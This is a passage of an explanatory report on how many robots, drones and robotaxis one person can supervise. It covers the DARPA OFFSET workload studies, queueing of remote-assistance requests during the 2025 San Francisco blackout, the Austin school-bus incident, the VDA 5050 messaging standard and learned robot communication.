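The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. In its last exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent drones and ground robots to find and secure targets in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Printed markers represented enemies, bombs, civilians and clues. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a nearby robot until a "medic" marker revived it. Unlike in combat, no real enemy was trying to jam the radios or shoot down the drones.

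In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and concluded, without qualification, that one person can supervise such a swarm. The team had two commanders, who normally took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week.

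The commander worked in a concrete building with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with the robots moving over it. The commander could shrink, turn or enlarge the model and point at a robot to see its battery level, equipment and current task. Coloured groups showed which robots were working together.

Most orders were "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could choose the robots for a tactic or leave the choice to the dispatcher, which picked suitable ones nearby. Each robot then planned its own route. Before a shift, the team wrote mission plans containing many tactics, and the commander released these in stages. On 16 November, the first wave of robots went out under a plan with just eight tactics.

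### How the researchers estimated workload

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speaking effort, and combined them with a figure for visual effort into one score, on a scale with 100 near the top. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less meant the commander had too little to do.

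Over twelve shifts, the software produced 12,181 usable estimates. None fell into the lowest band, and 377 counted as overload, which is about 3.1 percent, although Adams and colleagues report 3.2. About a sixth of the estimates came from a rainy day when the team used only virtual robots in a hotel conference room.

The small percentage is less precise than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual effort the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. Visual effort is probably the largest part of the job, and an average cannot show its peaks. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort. The scores can help identify the hard moments in a shift but give only a rough idea of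 how often the commanders were overloaded.

### What overloaded the commanders

The number of robots explains surprisingly little. The overload shares below come from the counts that Adams and colleagues report for each shift.

| Shift | Commanders | Real robots planned | Virtual robots planned | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | One | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | One | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
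| 13 November | One | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November | One | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | Two, one of them measured | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest share came from a shift with 26 virtual robots. The comparison is rough because the two commanders differed and some sensors were missing on some days. Still, what went wrong seems to have mattered more than the number of robots.

On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander launched as many robots as possible at once, and many blocked each other over the launch area. The robots could often sort this out themselves, but because of the visitors the commander stepped in early and wrote new tactics by hand. The commander's workload score reached its highest level of the whole exercise soon afterwards, while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their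 tasks or been disabled. Later in the shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries.

The longest overload, at four and a quarter minutes, came the next day. The radio network kept failing, and the team had switched to just 30 virtual robots. Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in strong wind, and some began to fall. The display was not receiving the robots' positions, so the commander could not begin recalling the drones until the connection returned, about six minutes after the launch.

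Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one was hard work. Once, one of them had to pick only the simulated drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people standing there. The commander could direct a large swarm as long as the dispatcher chose the robots. When the dispatcher could not be trusted, the usual fan-out limit returned, because the work grew with every robot on the list. The same commander recalled "flying blind" during periods when position reports were at least half a minute late.

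### How many robots were real, and who else was helping

The figure of 100 robots also needs qualification. On 16 November, the team placed 91 real robots in the launch area. The commander used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, so most of the time fewer than 74 were working. After the visitors had left, the team added 30 virtual robots, and the commander used 103 different robots, real and virtual. Virtual robots are easier to command because they carry out every tactic they receive and never block each other.

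On 17 November, one commander was due to command 118 real robots, but network failures meant that the team flew only two of them, as a test, before switching to virtual ones. The next day, two commanders shared 140 real robots and divided the town between them. One found that dividing the town lowered the workload, but the other found that it added to it, because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary.

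The commander was the only person giving orders to the robots, but many others helped keep the swarm running. One team member ran the dispatcher's computer, and others watched for danger in the field or changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones. Another told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. The researcher running the workload study also passed on radio messages.

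The other team, led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, set out this division of labour more openly. Taranta and colleagues describe five human roles:

- a swarm commander, who made and changed the mission plan;
- a swarm operator, who turned the plan into commands;
- a health engineer, who watched the network and the condition of individual robots;
- a field operations officer, who handled launch, recovery and safety;
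- field support staff, who moved and repaired the robots.

The team developed these roles over several exercises, and each carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. By the end of the exercise, one operator was commanding 174 real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator drew commands on a laptop with a mouse, and one typical mission needed only nine tactics to get all the available robots moving.

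With eight or nine support staff, the team numbered 12 or 13 people, not counting a network specialist from the radio supplier. There were about 14 robots per team member, or 58 per person if only the three people at screens count. The team's designers expect better hardware to reduce the need for field staff, which is reasonable, since a drone that changes its own battery doesn't need a person to do it. The commander and the health engineer are harder to remove because they did part of what "supervising" usually means.

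The 174 robots also had a fairly simple job. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the opening phase of scouting and surveillance. When hardware failed or the software could not handle a situation, the operator sometimes had no useful order to give, and robots stood idle. Taranta and colleagues had not yet formally studied the operator's performance.

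Together, the two teams make a good case that one trained person can command 100 or more robots when software chooses which robots to use and steers them. They do not show that the same person can also look after the robots, a job Northrop Grumman gave to someone else.

### Completing a mission and noticing a fault

A fleet can finish its work even when its supervisor misses much of what goes wrong. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how well the fleet did its work separately from how well the supervisor noticed problems. Their system shows a miniature city in a mixed-reality headset, which keeps the real room visible. Simulated drones photograph the walls of five buildings, and the supervisor can let them fly themselves, draw new routes or control one drone manually.

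Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute runs. Three times in each run, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked about the mission, such as which building would be finished next, and about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. A score of 1 meant every answer was right.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
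|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

When each pilot supervised 10 drones instead of 5, each drone inspected almost as many points and the pilots' knowledge of the mission fell only slightly, but their knowledge of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter. A manager who looked only at the inspection results would miss that drop and conclude that 10 drones per pilot worked nearly as well as 5.

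The fan-out formula would have led to the same conclusion. From earlier trials, Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives 10.6 drones. There is no need to add one, because the 263 seconds run from one interaction to the next and so already include the interaction itself. The researchers call this an upper bound, since real drones would have slower links and more trouble with positioning. But the pilots' awareness of faults had already fallen sharply at ten drones, so the formula seems to estimate how many drones pilots can keep working, not how many they can keep track of.

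The drop in points per drone at 15 drones may be due less to the pilots than it appears. There were only 532 points to inspect, and 15 drones covered about 480 of them, so some drones were probably running out of points to inspect.

With five drones, the pilots planned ahead and rerouted drones to finish buildings sooner, but with 15, most left the drones alone and reacted to alerts. Relying on alerts is sensible if the software raises one for every fault that matters. One licensed pilot said that five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it and 15 was only for a simulator.

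Six people are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely. The larger fleets also had more positioning faults, so the pilots had more to remember when the display froze. The study did not compare the headset with an ordinary screen, and seven minutes is too short to show how boredom or fatigue affects a supervisor. The gap between mission and fault awareness is still plausible, because progress on a building is easy to see and a stopped drone is one small mark among many.

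Fleet size can also change during a shift, as drones land to recharge or a colleague hands some over. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change itself makes the work harder. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

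The first experiment had 16 participants and between 4 and 20 drones, and the number of drones either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. People tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had already been at that level, and the same or a lower workload after a small increase. Accuracy hardly changed. The second experiment, with 18 participants and up to 24 drones, used jumps of 4 to 16 drones. With jumps of eight or more, the effect on workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

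Hunt and colleagues suggest that mental effort lingers after a busy spell and that a big jump resets it. For the small changes, a simpler explanation may be that people base each rating partly on the one before, which would produce both patterns without any lasting strain. The accuracy results are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that a supervisor who suddenly receives many more drones is more likely to miss something. But watching short clips for a missing colour is very different from supervising a fleet. The researchers chose the task to measure how many things people can keep track of, and they point out that software could often flag a real drone failure automatically.

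### US rules on pilots and drones

The US limit of one small drone per pilot comes from Part 107, the main set of federal rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The Federal Aviation Administration can waive the limit, and drone light shows use these waivers to fly hundreds of drones under one pilot. These shows are an extreme case of commanding a whole fleet at once, because the organisers fix every path beforehand and can keep the audience away from the area below.

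In August 2025, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, such as deliveries. The proposal places responsibility mainly on the company instead of an individual licensed pilot. Staff called flight coordinators would oversee largely automated flights, which could allow one person to watch several drones.

A ratio that is safe for a light show may not be safe for deliveries over a city, where routes change and drones meet other aircraft. Before approving a ratio, a regulator could ask the company to introduce faults without warning during trial flights and record how many the supervisor notices and how quickly. Neither OFFSET team reported such a test, and the FleetScape results suggest that a record of completed flights is a poor substitute for one.

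## What happens when many robots ask for help at once

One person can oversee more robots if the robots don't need watching. Under oversight by exception, the robots work on their own and send a request when their software can't resolve a situation. Robotaxi companies run their fleets this way, with staff who remotely assist any car that requests help. This saves a lot of human attention on an ordinary day, when requests come from different cars at different times. It becomes a problem when one event causes hundreds of cars to send the same request at once.

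### From a car's request to a person's advice

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. One of them, Aurora, runs driverless trucks that send a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania when they meet something like an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a truck follows the specialist's advice only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

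Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan with their request for help, according to the company's letter to Markey. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car checks its surroundings again before it moves. If advice can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its cars ask for help even in some cases where they could confidently proceed. Software passes each request to an available agent with the right training. The cars keep making their own decisions while they wait, and Waymo said in its reply to Markey that they settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. A car can also reject an agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

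Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence gets no help. When a car does request help, waiting a minute for a response does no harm at the kerb but holds up other traffic in the middle of a junction.

### A queue of stopped cars

Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 agents, and a power cut makes each car ask for help after every 10 minutes of driving. Each request takes an agent one minute to answer, and the car stays stopped until it gets the answer. These numbers are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret.

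At first, the cars send 100 requests a minute and the agents answer 70, so the backlog grows by 30 cars a minute. It stops growing only because stopped cars send no new requests. Once the system settles, the agents release 70 cars a minute, and each drives for 10 minutes before it asks again, so 700 cars are driving and 300 are stopped. Of those 300, 70 are talking to an agent and 230 are waiting. Since 70 cars leave the queue each minute, the average wait is 230 ÷ 70, or about 3.3 minutes.

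The same arithmetic gives very different results when one of the numbers changes:

| 1,000 cars | Agents | Driving time between requests | Time per answer | Cars held up | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 70 | 100 min | 1 min | 10 | Almost none |
| Power cut | 70 | 10 min | 1 min | 300 | 3.3 min |
| Power cut, harder questions | 70 | 10 min | 2 min | 650 | 16.6 min |
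| Power cut, fewer agents | 20 | 10 min | 1 min | 800 | 39 min |
| Power cut, half as many requests | 70 | 20 min | 1 min | 48 | Almost none |

On the ordinary day, ten agents are busy on average. Twenty agents would be plenty if the cars' problems were independent, because more than 20 cars would need help at once only about 0.2 percent of the time. But on the day of the power cut, those 20 agents would face a queue of 780 cars.

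Smaller shared problems can also leave too few agents available. If the ten requests a minute come in groups of ten, perhaps because ten cars meet the same street closure, the average stays the same, but three or more groups will arrive in about 8 percent of minutes, leaving 20 agents with at least 30 cars to handle. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies a form of remote support designed to create a batch of tasks from a single car. When the car's software can't fully interpret a situation, the system generates several possible futures and sends each to a different person.

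Researchers anticipated the problem well before robotaxis were common. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support automated vehicles across the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. In an emergency that stopped many vehicles at once, they would receive 147,000 requests. Even if every operator were at work, the last vehicle would wait more than half an hour.

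### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes also request an agent's confirmation before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

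They worked at first in this blackout too, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests for confirmation piled up faster than agents could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. Waymo kept the service running at first so that passengers could reach their destinations. When power took longer to return than the electricity company had estimated, Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

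Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they had 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Some cars therefore stopped more than once. (A summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stoppages, not cars.) At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car in person.

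SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. These are minimum figures. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records can't fully show the effect on emergency services.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its emergency department called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout, contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* recounts that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive, sending five messages in three hours.

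Waymo was slow to give details. In January, a company representative told the regulator that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" but withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The count of 1,593 became public only after a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it. Waymo's Sam Cooper spoke more frankly at the March hearing, saying "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

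Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right for the individual cars, which stopped and requested help when uncertain, as their designers intended. But the rule for requesting help was also software, and although it made sense for a small fleet, it became a hazard in a large one.

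Waymo responded by changing the rule with a fleet-wide update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This corresponds to the row of the queue model with half as many requests, where waiting nearly disappears with no added agents. People still make the decision, but engineers now make it once, in advance, for the whole fleet, instead of agents making it thousands of times, case by case.

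The update deals with dark traffic lights and may do little in a flood or an earthquake. Because it makes cars cross more decisively, it also makes it more important that they notice police officers, who directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November 2026 because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

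### Cars that block one another

Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suspects that companies in general are bad at sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when overloaded, which could make delays grow even faster than a staff shortage would. Smith was speculating about the cause in Waymo's case, and the company has not published how it prioritized requests that night.

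Under the invented power-cut figures, if five cars are lined up in one lane at the dark signal, the first waits 3.3 minutes for an agent and another minute for the answer. If each car has to ask separately, the second sends its request only after the first has driven off and it has moved up to the line, and that request joins the back of the queue. Clearing the lane this way takes more than 21 minutes, compared with little more than four if the first answer counts for all five cars.

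A shared answer can become outdated, for example if a police officer steps into the junction after the second car has gone, and a wrong answer sends all five cars the wrong way. Sharing would therefore suit a question such as "is this signal dark?" better than "is it safe to go now?", which each car has to check with its own sensors anyway.

Since the blackout, Waymo has introduced a triage system for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are in real time and can take cars out of service when the agents have too much to do. This is a sensible limit, provided the company acts before the cars are stuck, because a car that has already stopped in a junction may need an agent's help to leave it.

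### How many people are on duty

On 17 February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (*Advice, not control*, 2026). About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events, so fewer than 70 people can take the hardest requests in an emergency.

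Waymo reported a typical one-way delay on the link of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Other companies' figures are similar. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists 200 milliseconds for Nuro and 100 to 140 for May Mobility, whose worst case was 500. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from car to agent but only 80 from agent to car.

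Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety risk. They would be if the agents were driving, and Tesla lets its staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. They matter much less when agents only give advice. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time the agent takes to read the request and reply, lasts "a matter of seconds" on average. Using an agent in the Philippines adds perhaps a fifth of a second to that, whereas the delays in San Francisco came from requests waiting in the queue.

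The most useful figures would be how often cars ask for help and how often a person's answer changes what the car does. All seven companies refused to provide them. Waymo called them a trade secret and argued that people can't learn much about its cars from the raw number of requests, because the cars resolve most requests on their own. That is a reason to publish both figures, and a regulator can't work out how many agents a fleet needs without them.

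The published figures put an upper limit on how much human help each Waymo trip received. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of attention a week, and Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if no agent was ever idle, that is less than two minutes per trip on average. The true average must be lower, but the limit is too loose to show whether a typical trip involves several requests or none.

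Waymo's fleet has grown by half since then. The November 2026 recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. If there are still 70 agents on duty, each now serves 64 vehicles. Keeping February's ratio for 20,000 vehicles would take about 470 agents. For 70 agents to handle that fleet with the same workload as in February, each vehicle would have to ask for help about 85 percent less often. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially and expects this to continue. At the San Francisco hearing, however, the company would not say when it would increase its capacity, and a lower average would not protect the fleet if every car asked for help at once.

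A single agent could perhaps handle more than one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways to guide automated cars remotely through road works, found parallel requests feasible within limits. It concludes that the limit depends largely on how long the cars can be left alone and how many missed requests an agent can accept. Its participants were alert and rested, and an agent at the end of a long shift during a blackout would probably manage fewer requests.

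### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

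The car sent remote assistance a query about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a cause.

Markey's office asked whether a slow link or an agent without a US driving licence might be to blame. The agent's location makes both less likely but does not rule them out. Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 to update its software after earlier incidents with school buses, and the NTSB is investigating another incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

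The case weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, such as an instruction to drive into a cyclist. But the car in this case asked about the bus because it could not settle the matter itself, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. Cars are most likely to ask for help in situations like this, where they have too little information to judge the advice they get.

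Whether a human check adds safety depends partly on what the car does with the agent's answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car's software wrongly judges a loading school bus's signals inactive in 5 cases out of 100, and an agent makes the same mistake in 2. If the car always follows the agent, it will pass the bus in 2 cases out of 100. If it passes only when both judge the signals inactive, and their mistakes are unrelated, it will pass in 1 case out of 1,000.

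In practice, the mistakes won't be fully independent, because the agent sees the scene through the car's own cameras. A car that needs both to agree will also sometimes wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily. That delays the car a little, while the opposite mistake could kill a child, so it would make sense to let either one keep the car stopped and to require more evidence before it moves.

At the dark junctions in San Francisco, the cars already had a workable rule, so the confirmation added little, and waiting for it blocked ambulances and fire engines. In Austin, the car could have waited safely until the bus withdrew its stop arms, and the quick answer caused the harm. A human check is most useful when the person can recognise something that the car can't and the car can wait without endangering anyone. Before adding one, a company could measure how often its agents correctly answer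 the questions that the cars find hard, since they may be right much less often than on easy ones.

### Ranking requests for scarce attention

When there are more requests than agents, someone or something has to choose which to answer first. Suppose one agent has three requests, each of which takes a minute. The first came from a car at the kerb, the second from a car with four others stuck behind it, and the third from a car blocking a fire engine. Answering them in order of arrival delays the fire engine by three minutes. Answering them in reverse delays it by one, and the car at the kerb waits two minutes longer, which hardly matters.

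The hard part of ranking requests is knowing which car is blocking a fire engine, because the car itself may not detect it. In San Francisco, the people who knew were waiting on hold. A good ranking therefore needs a way for outsiders to add urgent information to the queue without first waiting in another one.

Earlier researchers had tried weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each request, or using software to filter requests before they reached the operator. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extended the problem to robots that are still learning. The fleet can learn each time a person helps one of these robots, so the choice of which robot to help also affects how much help the fleet will need later. A robot with a rare but trivial problem might rank below one whose problem will soon occur across the fleet.

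*IIFL* (2023) extends this approach to human supervisors who differ in how they would handle a situation. At every step, software matches people with robots, with each person helping at most one robot. The goal is to maximize the return on human effort, which is the fleet's average performance divided by the amount of human help. If a fleet makes 100 deliveries with 50 minutes of help, its return is two deliveries per minute of help. If better ranking lets it make 96 deliveries with 24 minutes of help, the return doubles to four, even though the fleet makes four fewer deliveries. A company that used this measure alone could neglect a robot that took a lot of effort to help but was dangerous to leave.

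Another weakness of the measure for a fleet on public roads is that *IIFL* assumes the robots work independently, so in its model freeing one robot never frees those stuck behind it. Smith criticised the same assumption in the handling of Waymo's jams.

More recent work tries to get robots to send fewer and better requests. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 134 simulated runs in which a robot explored tunnel-like spaces and people sometimes guided it. The program learned to estimate how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would improve the result. It tends to ask for help when the first estimate is low and the second is high. A robot stuck where people rarely manage to help therefore sends fewer requests.

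Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected in its pictures. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. The robot sent no alerts in one session, used a fixed rule in another, such as sending an alert after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, and used the learned program in the third.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned program |
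|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned program interrupted people less, and each interruption achieved more. The robot also recovered slightly faster, in 11 seconds instead of 14, but that difference could be due to chance. People did not trust the robot more or find the alerts more useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule is easier to understand because it reacts to things people can see, such as a robot standing still.

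A simpler program may provide much of the benefit. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also tried a program that had the robot ask for help whenever the first estimate fell below a set limit and the second rose above another. Its gain in explored area over the fixed rule was more than half that of the learned program. This version is also easier to check when the robot fails to ask, because a supervisor can read the two estimates and their limits.

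The learned program sent 37 percent fewer alerts than the fixed rule. In the invented power cut, a reduction of that size would leave about 16 minutes between requests instead of 10, and 70 agents could then keep up. But the study involved one robot at a time, and Jiang and colleagues leave fleets whose robots compete for attention to future work. Their program also scores help only by its value to the robot that asks. In a traffic jam, it could hold back a request from a car that had little to gain from moving, even if an ambulance were behind it.

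## Messages people can read and messages robots learn

A robotaxi's request for help has to make sense to a person, but most messages in a fleet pass only between machines, and engineers can choose whether people will be able to read them. In a readable message, people have defined every field or word in advance. A learned message is usually a list of numbers whose meaning arose in training and was never written down. The choice affects what a supervisor, or the supervisor's software, can check before a robot moves.

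### A warehouse exchange in VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is a message format that people can read and that lets one dispatcher direct warehouse and factory vehicles from different manufacturers. Two German industry associations publish it, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for mechanical engineering, and its use is voluntary. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April, with new support for robots that plan their own routes. The full text is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

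The dispatcher keeps a map of points joined by stretches of route. An order lists in sequence the points a vehicle should pass and marks each as released or planned. The vehicle may drive only the released part and must stop at the last released point unless the dispatcher releases more. The planned part shows where the vehicle will probably go next, and the dispatcher can still change it.

The two orders in this example are VDA's own. The other messages are invented but follow its rules.

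| Sender | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Order 1234, update 0: f, d and g released; b and h planned | The vehicle may drive to g |
| Vehicle | Status: passed d; g, b and h still to come; driving; no errors | The dispatcher can follow its progress |
| Dispatcher | Order 1234, update 1: g, b and h released; i planned | The vehicle may drive on to h |
| Vehicle | Status: passed b; critical error, cannot reach h | The vehicle has stopped and waits for instructions |
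| Dispatcher | Immediate command: cancel order 1234 | The vehicle drops the order |
| Vehicle | Status: cancellation finished | The vehicle can take a new order |

The second order starts with g, the last point already released. If the vehicle had missed an update in between, the points would not match and the vehicle would reject the second order.

The dispatcher cannot take back a released stretch. Wireless messages may arrive late or not at all, so the dispatcher has to assume the vehicle has already driven there. It can try to cancel the order, but VDA considers that unreliable for the same reason. A vehicle that loses contact keeps going to its last released point.

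Suppose the points are 10 metres apart and the vehicle drives at 2 metres a second. Under the first order, a vehicle that lost contact at f could drive on for 20 metres, which takes 10 seconds. Releasing five more points would reduce braking, but the vehicle could then travel 70 metres out of contact. People could therefore usefully set a limit, before a shift, on how much of the route is released at once. VDA leaves that choice to the companies running the fleet.

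A vehicle sends a status report whenever certain things change, such as its load or the last point it passed, and at least every 30 seconds. Errors have four levels:

- a warning, such as a dirty laser scanner, needs no immediate attention;
- an urgent error, such as a low battery, needs attention while the vehicle carries on;
- a critical error, such as a missing load, halts the vehicle, which keeps its order until the dispatcher cancels it and can then take another;
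- a fatal error, such as losing track of its own position, requires a person.

Every vehicle must also accept immediate commands to pause, resume and cancel. A pause stops automatic driving even between points, but a lift that cannot safely stop halfway will finish its movement. After a cancellation, a vehicle that follows fixed lines may drive on to the next point.

### What a program can check in these messages

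Because the fields have fixed meanings, an engineer can write a program that checks, for example:

- whether two vehicles have clearance for the same stretch at once;
- whether a vehicle has entered a blocked zone or is exceeding a zone's speed limit;
- whether reports have gone missing, since a counter rises by one with each message;
- whether two vehicles that plan their own routes expect to reach the same spot at the same time.

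The last check is possible because version 3.0 has such vehicles share their planned paths, with estimated arrival times for the nearer points.

The program cannot check whether a report is true. A report from a vehicle with an undetected two-metre position error will look normal in every field, and a hostile robot could deliberately send false data. Reports can also be out of date. On a long aisle with no points to pass, a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second could travel 60 metres between reports, although an optional feed can supply positions more often.

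The messages don't show why the dispatcher chose a route, because VDA leaves traffic logic out of the standard. The standard also leaves out safety requirements and cybersecurity, so a fleet can follow the format perfectly and still be unsafe.

### How two robots come to share a code

Engineers who use learned messages train one neural network to turn the sender's observations into a message, and another to choose the receiver's action from that message and the receiver's own observations. They don't define the message's fields themselves. Training adjusts both networks to increase the robots' shared reward.

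A very small case shows how this works. Suppose a scout can see which of two corridors is clear, and a second robot, the navigator, cannot. Let *x* be 1 if the left corridor is clear and −1 if the right one is. The scout sends the number *m* = *ux*, and the navigator goes left with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*wm*)). Training can change only *u* and *w*. In both cases, the chance that the navigator picks the clear corridor is:

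*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*uw*))

If *u* and *w* are both 0, the navigator is guessing and *P* is 50 percent. *P* is 98 percent if both are 2 or both are −2, because only their product matters. A message of 2 means "left is clear" after a training run that ends with both at 2, but "right is clear" after one that ends with both at −2. If an engineer pairs the scout from one run with the navigator from the other, the product is −4 and the navigator picks the clear corridor only 2 percent of the time.

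The gradient, the rate at which *P* changes with one of the numbers, is *wP*(1 − *P*) for *u* and *uP*(1 − *P*) for *w*. The scout's code can therefore improve only if the navigator already responds to it a little, and the navigator's response can improve only if the scout already uses the code a little. Training usually starts from small random numbers, and here their signs determine which code the robots learn.

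The modern version of this research dates from 2016. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) describes three systems from that year. In RIAL, each agent learned separately from reward and treated the others as part of its surroundings. In DIAL, the gradient passed back from the receiver to the sender through the message, which made learning faster and more stable. CommNet trained one network for all the agents and averaged their messages. People could not readily interpret the messages in any of the three systems.

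### Teaching agents words, or letting them invent some

One remedy is to teach the agents a human vocabulary. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) did this in five simulated tasks, including catching prey, gathering resources and moving to landmarks. A program with hand-written rules supplied correct descriptions of what each agent saw, such as "Prey West". The agents learned to produce and understand these descriptions while learning the task.

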